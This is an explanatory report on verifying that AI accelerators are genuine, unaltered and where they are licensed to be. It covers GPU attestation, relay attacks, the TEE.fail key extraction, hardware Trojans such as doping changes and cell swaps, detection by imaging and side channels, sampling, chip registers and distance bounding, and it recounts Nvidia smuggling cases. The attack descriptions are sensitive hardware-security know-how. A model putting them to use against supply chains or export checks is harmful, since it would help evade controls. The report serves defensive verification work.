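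An inspector on site can disconnect the servers from the network, but a replica might contain a radio. It is safer to move a few GPUs into the inspector's own computer, inside an enclosure that blocks outside signals, and request the reports there. Any key that signs the reports must then be inside the enclosure. If 100 of the 1,000 GPUs are replicas, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the operator can't swap the hardware beforehand.

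A response-time limit is less disruptive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 1 millisecond for every 100 kilometres between the two ends. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU needs between 18 and 22 milliseconds to produce a report. The inspector has to allow 22 milliseconds to avoid rejecting genuine chips. A distant GPU that finishes in 18 has 4 milliseconds left for the signal's round trip, so it could be up to 400 kilometres away. This limit would expose chips moved from Malaysia to China, but not chips moved to the next building. A tighter limit needs an exchange in which the chip does almost no calculation, so that nearly all the measured time is travel time.

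The verifier can also try to check that the GPU that produced the attestation report is the one doing the work. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data from the server's operator, the driver and GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt the traffic between them. If the verifier's own software controls the driver's end, the verifier can send calculations through this connection and have some assurance that the attested GPU performs them. But the software runs on the prover's server, so the verifier first needs a reason to trust that server.

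The problem grows with the size of the system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, gave a conference talk about attesting Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines dozens of GPUs, processors and switches. In their summary, they list several challenges they have encountered, including tying separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

### TEE.fail and other attacks on servers

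A server's main processor can produce attestation reports too. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on such a TEE, which runs the GPU driver, holds the keys for the encrypted connection and can run the software that checks the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the TEE also undermines the GPU's protection.

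In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that they extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had passed Intel's own checks as up to date and fully trusted. They needed physical access and used a device that monitors traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. With an extracted key, they could sign false reports about software that had no protection.

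The researchers presented a GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without any TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. The attack was a relay in practice. The GPU's signature was genuine, but because the server's report was false, there was no reason to believe that the GPU belonged to that server.

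TEE.fail extended earlier work on older servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack disclosed a month before TEE.fail. Researchers used it to obtain an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes, also with less than $1,000 of hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) mentions Battering RAM, another attack from that period that also used a physical device on older Intel servers.

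Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its security promises. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia's position was less clear. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against devices that intercept memory traffic among Nvidia's goals, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks".

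The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider has guards and a reputation to protect. It gives an export official little assurance, because the official suspects the operator, who has the servers, plenty of time and no guards to avoid.

Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible because Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. They say affected services have responded either by checking that a server is in a secure data centre or by accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Flashbots, for example, is helping to design a "Proof-of-Cloud" system that admits only machines in approved data centres. Both responses again require trust in whoever operates the facility.

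Extracting a key from the GPU itself should be harder. Gu and colleagues explain that opening the package to probe its connections is difficult and may destroy the chip, though Nvidia does not claim to protect against such attacks. No one appears to have published a successful extraction of an H100's device key. The lack of a published extraction is only weak evidence about what a government laboratory could do, especially one that could sacrifice several GPUs while learning how.

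### One key per chip or one secret per design

For TEE.fail, researchers also built an automated service that produced false reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to download versions issued after 9 November. Verifiers who did so would reject the false reports, but a sample checking tool supplied with the service used an older saved list and would still accept them.

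Revocation works only after someone discovers the leak. TEE.fail disclosed its attack publicly, but a smuggler would keep a stolen key secret. A verifier might notice the same device identity in two places at once, so it makes sense to challenge all the chips at a site at the same time and compare the results with those from other sites. Revoking a certificate makes the chip fail later checks, but the chip can still compute unless some other mechanism, such as a licence it needs to run, depends on those checks.

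Even so, a key in each chip limits the damage far better than hidden timing does.

| | Device key in each chip | Hidden timing shared by a model |
|---|---|---|
| What one disclosure allows | Impersonation of one registered chip | Clones that can pass as any chip of that model |
| Revocation | The maker revokes one certificate | Verifiers would have to reject every genuine chip as well |
| Effect on other owners | None | All lose their proof of authenticity |
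| Fix for new chips | A different key, which each chip gets anyway | A redesign and new masks |
| What the verifier needs from the maker | Certificates, revocation status and reference values | The hidden paths, or tests that reveal them |

The advantage shrinks if the leaked key is one that many chips depend on. Anyone who stole the private key of the authority that certifies Nvidia's devices could create certificates for any number of fake chips. Petrie warns that a stolen firmware-signing key would let an attacker make modified firmware appear legitimate. Like hidden timing, these keys are shared secrets, but the maker can keep them in a few well-guarded places, while the timing is physically present in every chip a customer buys.

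Device keys also make the verifier more dependent on the maker after the sale. Intel runs a service that checks servers and their GPUs together, but it forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A verifier can run the checking software itself, but still needs Nvidia's revocation data and reference values. Nvidia also does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips that act as roots of trust in some of its products, so a verifier cannot appoint another authority for those chips.

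## Showing that a chip has not been altered

An H100 with a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to its circuits) can still pass attestation, because attestation covers only firmware and settings. A verifier has to examine the hardware to rule out a Trojan.

### Where someone could make a change

The right check depends on when the change happened. The Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* identifies three stages when someone could feasibly add a backdoor: design, fabrication, and the final stage of assembly, testing, marking and packaging. Someone can also change the board or firmware after that.

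A change made during design becomes part of the approved layout. The finished chip matches that layout, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the change. Someone has to review the design itself, which is hard because engineers normally test whether a chip does what it should, not whether it can also do something else.

If someone alters the layout file on its way to the foundry, or the masks inside the foundry, the chip will differ from the design the company approved. According to EEJournal, researchers at Tallinn University of Technology have shown that a Trojan can get into a chip's masks this way.

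A packaging company could replace the accelerator's silicon or add a small chip beside it in the same package. A board maker could add a component that records signals between the accelerator and the rest of the server. Either addition would leave the accelerator's own silicon exactly as designed. Attestation is the better check for a firmware change.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan usually has a payload, which does the damage, and a trigger, which keeps the payload inactive until a rare event occurs. In an accelerator, the payload might leak the device key or switch off the signature check so that the chip accepts firmware from someone other than Nvidia.

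The trigger might be a particular 64-bit number arriving on a set of wires. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ possibilities. Flashbots estimates that a circuit that recognises one such number needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, which is about one in every 200 million transistors in an H100.

Some Trojans add no gates. In 2013, Becker and colleagues published one that changes only the doping of certain transistors, which is the implanting of impurities in silicon to control how it conducts electricity. N-type impurities supply extra electrons, while P-type impurities leave gaps where electrons are missing, and a transistor needs regions of both types in the right arrangement. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) gives the example of a transistor whose two ends are normally P-type. If the factory makes them N-type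 instead, the ends short-circuit and the transistor no longer works as a switch.

*CRESS* (2026) examines a subtler version of the 2013 Trojan. The target is a circuit that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher, using special gates whose power use should reveal nothing about the data. The foundry changes only one mask, which controls doping, so that the power use of some gates depends on the data. An attacker then measures the circuit's power use during many encryptions and calculates the expected power use for each possible value of a small piece of the key. The value whose predictions best fit the measurements is probably correct, and the attacker repeats the process for the other pieces.

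A change in doping is hard to see because it affects neither the transistor's shape nor its wiring, and an ordinary electron microscope image shows mainly shapes and materials. *CRESS* seems to go too far, though, in saying that electron microscopes cannot detect such a change at all. In passive voltage contrast, a method mentioned in *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, differently doped regions charge differently under the electron beam and so look brighter or darker. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) also cite a way to make doping visible in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, but expect that doing this evenly across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive.

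### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct way to find changes made in the foundry is to photograph the circuits and compare them with the layout. A laboratory has to remove the package and grind or etch away material to reach the circuits, which destroys the chip.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method on four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes. These are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors. The team removed silicon from the back of each chip until the transistor layer was visible, then took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software stitched the images together, corrected distortion and aligned them with the layout.

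The software could then cut out each standard cell and check it separately. Standard cells are ready-made groups of transistors that perform a simple function, such as AND, or store a bit. Designers assemble most of a chip's logic from a library of these cells that the foundry supplies. Filler cells, which do no calculation, fill the gaps.

The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one group changed the layout files instead, planting ten differences per chip. In four places, the altered layout showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, as if someone had added the cell in the foundry. In six others, it showed the wrong type of logic cell, as if someone had replaced the original cell. A second group had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

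| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The second group found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The university expects better results from a clean room and from microscopes designed for imaging chips.

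These results are encouraging for chips of this size. But the first group placed its changes at random, while a real attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to identify those replacements. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to locate its vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright spots. They then compared types that have the same width but different functions, since an attacker could swap these without disturbing their neighbours. The similarity of two types is the number of matching vias divided by the number of distinct via positions across both. If 12 of 16 positions match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

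Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but the 28 nm library had five pairs with a score of 1, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Many of the most similar pairs were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

Dorschel and colleagues applied their method to the original experiment and found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed at 28 nm. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

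The method cannot detect a swap between two cells with identical via patterns, and a few such swaps can be enough for a serious attack. Dorschel and colleagues prepared two altered layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor, but did not manufacture either. They swapped two cells in the 28 nm layout and three in the 65 nm layout. With these changes, every program on the processor would run with the highest privileges and could read secret keys. A tester would notice this Trojan as soon as a program did something the processor should have forbidden, and hiding it behind a trigger would require many more changes.

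Designers can defend against these swaps by avoiding cells that look identical. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs from the design, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Designers have to exclude the cells before manufacture, so this defence does not help with accelerators already in use.

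### Imaging current accelerators

The smallest process tested in both experiments was 28 nm, which is much older than the process TSMC uses for the H100. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart at smaller sizes, although they had only one 28 nm library to study. Flashbots also expects Trojans to be harder to find as features shrink. But features shrink less than the process names suggest. According to Flashbots, the gates in a 2 nm process are still about 45 nm apart. No published test appears to have compared a complete AI accelerator with its layout.

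Large chips also take a long time to image. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image the 826 square millimetres of an A100. Faster microscopes could shorten this, and several could share the work if the laboratory had several chips, but smaller features need more detailed images, which take longer.

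The 28 nm chip also produced about one false alarm for every 4,000 cells. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce around 245,000, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about two working years. A verifier might therefore image only the most sensitive parts, such as the root of trust and the circuits that check firmware signatures, but would then miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

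### Finding a golden reference

A verifier needs something trustworthy to compare a chip with, called a golden reference. The chip's layout can serve as the reference for detecting changes made in the foundry, if the verifier can get it. According to Flashbots, foundries keep their process details secret, and their confidentiality agreements prevent designers from publishing layouts. When Flashbots wrote its article, the most advanced process with openly available details was a 130 nm process.

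Flashbots suggests showing the files to a small group of inspectors. The inspectors would confirm that the layout follows from a published netlist and that images of the chip match the layout. Outsiders would have to trust at least one inspector, but would not need to see the files.

The reference can also be a golden chip, which *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines as one known to work as specified and to have no malicious modifications. Comparing chips with each other is not enough to show that one is golden, because the foundry may have put the same Trojan in all of them. *Provably Complete Hardware Trojan Detection Using Test Point Insertion* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes an early solution from 2007. Researchers measured properties such as power use on a few chips, then took those chips apart to check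 them. They used the measurements as a fingerprint for the rest of the batch.

### Delays, power and emissions

A verifier with a trusted fingerprint can test other chips without destroying them. An extra gate connected to a wire slows the signals on it slightly, draws a little power and emits a weak electromagnetic signal. Normal manufacturing variation has similar effects, which makes added gates harder to detect.

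Path delays could still reveal a Trojan if measurements of other paths show how fast the gates on that chip are. Suppose a path has 20 gates, each with a planned delay of 10 picoseconds (ps), and a Trojan adds 2 ps to the total of 200. If the gates on genuine chips can be 5% faster or slower than planned, 202 ps looks normal. But if other paths show that these particular gates are 3% slow on this chip, the path should take 206 ps without the Trojan and 208 ps with it.

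Wei and colleagues express this idea as a set of equations, in which the measured delay of each path equals the sum of its gate delays, a measurement error, and an extra term that should be zero if there is no Trojan. With enough paths, software can estimate all the gate delays and check whether any of the extra terms clearly differ from zero. Some paths split and rejoin, so a tester cannot tell which branch was measured. They add flip-flops at these points to measure each branch separately, and use a SAT solver to choose the inputs.

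In tests on benchmark circuits, this method covered every location in the circuit and slowed the chip by less than 5%, but the tests did not include a modern processor. The designer has to include the extra flip-flops from the start, and the verifier needs access to the scan chain, which the maker may have locked.

Power is easier to measure, but the results are harder to interpret. An H100 can draw 700 watts. If all its transistors used equal power, a 400-transistor trigger would use 3.5 millionths of a watt. Wei and colleagues write that leakage, the current that flows even through idle transistors, varies exponentially with manufacturing differences, and that estimating it for each gate requires too many equations when a chip has millions of them. A probe that picks up emissions from one small area would reduce the background signal, but an accelerator's heat sink would be in the way.

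These measurements may be more useful for choosing which chips to examine further. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes a quick power test for every device, closer checks for the few that look unusual, and a full forensic examination for fewer still. A chip with a Trojan that passed the quick test would not get the later checks. The paper's example is a drone with several small control chips, whose power use is much simpler than an accelerator's.

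### Seeing through the package

An inspector can see inside a chip's package without opening it by using micro-CT, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. Silicon Semiconductor (2023), a trade magazine, describes micro-CT as a non-destructive inspection method for advanced packaging. The inspector could compare this picture with one of a trusted package to find an extra piece of silicon or a changed connection. The same approach could find an added component on a circuit board.

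This equipment can't show individual transistors, which are far too small. More powerful X-ray methods can image the circuits themselves, but Flashbots says they are extremely expensive and need a machine the size of a building. Dorschel and colleagues identify the machine as a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

Infrared light is a cheaper option because it passes through silicon but not metal. Flashbots describes a technique called IRIS that shines it through the back of a chip to show which areas have no transistors. An inspector could see logic in a space that should be empty, but not what it does or how it is wired. The inspector might find a trigger of 400 transistors, but would not find a swap of two cells or a change in doping.

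### Tamper-evident enclosures

An enclosure or seal can show whether anyone has opened a device since its last inspection. It may be as simple as a sticker that tears, or it may be a fine mesh of wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. Some PUFs can also reveal tampering. If drilling into the chip disturbs the manufacturing variations from which the PUF derives its key, the chip can no longer produce the right key.

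An enclosure gives no evidence of anything that happened before it was closed, so the verifier has to inspect the chip first. The enclosure then makes it harder to check the chip again. IRIS needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which a protective mesh or coating blocks. Flashbots points out that if the first inspector adds the protection, a second inspector can check only that it is intact, and has to trust the first inspector about the chip inside.

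Flashbots also proposes sending each chip a random challenge every few minutes or hours. A chip would miss replies if an attack took it offline for longer than that, but a network failure could also cause missed replies. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats seals, PUFs and signing keys as useful but never as the only layer of defence. Its design relies on guards and inspectors to ensure that devices are installed and wired correctly, and avoids detailed inspection of the silicon.

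| Check | What it needs | What it can find | Damage to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging the transistor layer | The layout and a laboratory | Added or replaced cells, unless they look alike | Destroys it |
| Path delays | A timing reference and scan access | Gates that slow a measured path | None |
| Power or emissions | A golden chip or a reliable model | Larger or constantly active circuits | None |
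| Infrared imaging | The expected layout and a clear view of the back | Logic in unexpected places | None |
| X-ray of the package | A picture of a trusted package | Extra silicon or changed connections | Normally none |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | An earlier inspection | Later opening or drilling | None |

### How many chips to destroy

Since imaging destroys a chip, a verifier can check only a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a fraction f of a large batch is altered, one randomly chosen chip is unaltered with probability 1 − f. The probability that all n chips in the sample are unaltered is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

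P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To reach 95% when 1% of the chips are altered, (0.99)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05 or less. This takes 299 samples.

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million before any laboratory work. Small batches need slightly fewer samples because each unaltered chip the verifier removes raises the share of altered chips among the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with ten altered chips, 258 samples are enough, which is still about a quarter of the batch.

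The formula assumes that the test always recognises an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, the effective fraction drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the verifier needs 598 samples. Even that may be too few, because the calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If an attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, the same test will miss every altered chip, however many the verifier destroys.

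### A few targeted chips

Sampling also works badly if the attacker needs only a few altered chips. If five chips in a batch of 100,000 are altered, a sample of 299 has about a 1.5% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to destroy about 45,000 chips.

A foundry can't easily alter only a few chips. Chips made from the same masks share any change to those masks, so a perfect test of one chip would find it. To alter only some chips, the foundry needs a second set of masks or has to modify chips one at a time. It also has to get the altered chips to the right buyer. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer who altered a few could not choose who received them.

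According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if overseers also watched production, an attacker would have to tamper with several machines unnoticed, add backdoors to particular batches, and rig the random draw so that the altered chips went to a testing site the attacker controlled. Even then, the final round of sampling might catch an altered chip.

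Random assignment does not protect against a buyer who alters chips after delivery. A data-centre operator could alter only five boards, and testing samples taken at the factory would not detect the change. The verifier would have to take samples from the data centre, and the operator would lose working accelerators.

The draw also has to be fair. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests registering every chip in a batch before a public random draw decides which ones to test. The organisers could secretly include some deliberately altered chips, which would show whether the inspectors were doing their job and how often they missed a change. An unsolved problem is that a destroyed chip can no longer sign anything with its device key, so it is hard to prove that a picture of a Trojan came from a particular registered chip. A dishonest inspector could use this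 to frame a manufacturer.

### Combining the checks

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues consider attacks from design through to manufacture and identify those likely to do the most damage. They conclude that no existing countermeasure is sufficient alone. They recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips and stages of work where a successful attack would have the worst consequences.

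Their conclusion fits the experimental evidence. Imaging cannot find a Trojan that is already in the approved layout, and a design review cannot find one that the foundry adds later. Imaging would also miss a Trojan made of lookalike cells. An ordinary test of the chip's functions might expose such a Trojan if it is always active, but not if it activates only on a rare trigger.

Dorschel and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest checks, which are digitally signing the layout file, limiting who can open it, and recording every change. The designer then avoids lookalike cells, and the manufacturer runs routine electrical and power tests. Imaging comes next, and only the most sensitive chips would justify the cost of making their doping visible.

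For an accelerator, tiers could apply to different parts of the same server. The circuits that hold the device key and check firmware signatures might get a full design review and detailed imaging of sampled chips, while a fan controller might get only a quick power test. But someone would have to check that the less protected parts could not interfere with the more important ones. For example, an attacker could use a voltage regulator to disturb the power supply while the accelerator checks a signature.

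Ilhan and colleagues also call for neutral third parties to verify manufacturing, and for ways to share the necessary data without exposing trade secrets. Additional layers add little security if the same people control them all. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a framework for studying collusion among participants in the supply chain. For example, a foundry and a testing company could together alter a chip and then certify it, and the buyer would see what looked like two independent approvals.

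## What authentication adds to export controls

Smugglers have little reason to trade in fake accelerators. Their customers want to train and run AI models, and the simplest way to satisfy them is to supply genuine Nvidia chips. A smuggled H100 passes any test of whether it is genuine, including attestation. Smugglers may want such tests themselves. The Department of Justice alleges in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that one defendant helped recruit people to inspect relabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong.

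Checking that a chip is genuine does little to stop smuggling, but identifying the individual chip can do more, because an export licence covers particular goods for a particular buyer. An inspector who can identify each chip can check whether the licensed ones are still where they should be.

### Two smuggling cases

The case with the recruited inspectors came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Department of Justice announced in December 2025. Part of the case is settled, as Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military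 grade AI chips* adds that Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect some of the chips in person. Those chips then went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

The charges against two other men were still allegations at the time of the announcement. Prosecutors say associates of one of them, Fanyue Gong, bought Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, who claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist, and the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. Covering Katy News reports that an undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse and that federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

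In the second case, prosecutors say that smugglers staged replicas of Supermicro servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. The $2.5 billion figure often reported for the case is the value of the servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

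Inspectors were allegedly deceived at least twice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 check in which Supermicro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. According to the indictment, the team saw non-working dummies, and the real servers had already gone to China. That December, on the eve of a US Commerce Department inspection, a camera allegedly recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

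Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes the general account much more credible, but it doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

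### Which checks would have worked

The table lists each deception with a check that would probably have exposed it. "Alleged" means the detail comes from a complaint or indictment, even where a defendant has since pleaded guilty to related charges.

| Deception | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False papers about the goods and their recipients | Hsu pleaded guilty | Opening the boxes and investigating the buyer |
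| Nvidia labels replaced with "SANDKYAN" labels | Alleged | Opening the boxes, or attestation to identify the model |
| Straw purchasers | Alleged | Investigating the buyer, or later checking that the chips are still there |
| Non-working servers shown to inspectors | Alleged | Switching on a server that the inspector chooses |
| Serial-number stickers moved to dummies | Alleged | Comparing device certificates with a register |
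| A broker posing as a legal assistant | Alleged | Checking the person's identity |

Dummy servers are the easiest of these to catch. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, an inspector only had to switch one on. If a more careful smuggler replaced a fifth of the servers with dummies and left the rest running, testing 14 servers at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Unlike imaging, attestation doesn't damage the chip, so the inspector could test every server. The inspector would still have to rule out a relay, in which a dummy forwards the challenge to a real GPU elsewhere.

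Inspectors need a better check than reading labels, because a printed serial number identifies only the sticker, which anyone can move with a hair dryer. A GPU's device certificate corresponds to a key inside the chip. If an inspector has a list of the certificates that belong in each server, moving a sticker to another machine will not deceive the inspector.

Attestation would be less convenient for a customs officer at a port. Many data-centre GPUs come as bare modules that work only in a special server board, so the officer would need suitable equipment. The officer would probably recognise an H100 sooner by opening a box from SANDKYAN and comparing the contents with a photograph. It is harder to pick out that box from among thousands that contain real computer parts.

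Testing a chip cannot show that its buyer is a front for someone else. False buyers and destinations also appear in the newer cases. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with smuggling over $300 million in servers to China, allegedly using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). In another case, the Department of Justice says three people used the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers bound for China.

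*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), from the think tank IAPS, recommends that exporters search company records for hidden links to restricted buyers and compare a customer's declared use with its actual business. These checks take place before the sale and don't reveal where the chips go afterwards. To track them after the sale, a government needs some way to find the same chips again.

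### Matching chips to a register

A chip register would list every controlled accelerator with its owner and approved location. Different companies already hold parts of this information. Nvidia knows which device certificates it has issued. A server maker knows which GPUs it put in which server, the exporter knows each server's buyer and licence, and the operator knows where it installed the server.

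An inspector could then compare the chips registered at a site with those that answer a challenge there.

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Registered at the site and answers | The chip is in place, provided that the inspector has ruled out a relay |
| Registered at the site but doesn't answer | Diversion, a fault, a repair, or a server that is switched off |
| Answers but belongs at another site | Diversion or an unreported transfer |
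| Answers but has no entry | A sale before the register began, or a gap in the records |
| Answers at two sites at once | A relay or a copied key |

A count cannot distinguish these cases, as the alleged inspection in August 2025 illustrates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If Nvidia's staff read certificates from running GPUs, the count is strong evidence, but if they read labels, it could fail in the same way as Supermicro's.

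Faulty chips are a weakness in any register. Suppose 3% of the GPUs at a site with 10,000 fail each year. The operator would have 300 real failures to report, and a dishonest operator could explain missing chips by reporting working ones as broken too. The maker could require the operator to return each failed chip before it supplied a replacement. But a dead chip can't sign anything, so the maker would have to identify it by markings or other physical features.

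A register would also help investigators who have already found a smuggled chip. They could use its certificate to identify the first recorded buyer, even if someone had removed all the labels. In a case like Gong's, they could find out which straw purchaser had bought each GPU and look for other purchases by the same person.

### Location from response time

Inspections cost money and happen only occasionally. A chip's response time could give more frequent evidence of where it is. Since signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms), a round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the trusted server that challenged it. Suppose a server in Singapore challenges a GPU that should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, and the reply takes 5 ms. The GPU must be within 500 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres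 from Singapore, so a GPU there could not have replied in less than 20 ms.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because bends in the cable, router delays and the chip's own response time all slow the reply. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove smuggling. To reduce the effect of these delays, the server can send many challenges and keep the fastest result. A private radio link could be faster than fibre, since signals in air travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A verifier concerned about this should allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

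The method works well in Malaysia because China is far away. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out a location in China only if the round trip took well under 2 ms. That leaves little time for routing delays or the chip's own processing.

#### Why the chip has to prove its identity

A response time shows only that something answered from nearby. If the challenge is an ordinary network message, a smuggler can send the GPU to China and leave a cheap computer in Johor to reply. The reply has to come from the registered chip, but producing a signature may take longer than the journey. A fast exchange can get round this by leaving the signature until the end:

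1. The chip picks a long secret random number, m, and sends the server a hash of it. The hash commits the chip to m without revealing it.
2. The server sends its own random number, r, and starts a clock.
3. The chip combines r and m by writing 1 wherever their bits differ and returns the result. The server stops the clock.
4. The chip reveals m and signs both numbers with its device key. The server checks the signature, the hash and the earlier reply.

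A computer in Johor can't answer in time on behalf of a GPU in China because it doesn't know m. It could send the GPU a guess at r beforehand to get an early answer, but the GPU would later sign the wrong number. Cryptographers call this kind of exchange distance bounding.

The exchange depends on the firmware being unaltered and the key existing only in the registered chip. Altered firmware could give m to the nearby computer. If the key can be extracted, the smuggler can put a copy in that computer, which will report from Johor for years while the GPU works in China. Location checks would therefore give smugglers a new reason to extract device keys.

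Avellar writes that delay-based methods could build on existing attestation at fairly low cost, but would reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The Commerce inspection in the Supermicro case concerned servers that were supposedly in storage, so a lack of reports from them would have looked normal. A regulator could set a deadline for each exported chip's first report and inspect any buyer who misses it.

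### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia already collects some of this information through a product called Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) presents as a way to monitor and optimise large groups of GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore does not provide attestation for the H100 and H200 from the smuggling cases, which are Hopper chips.

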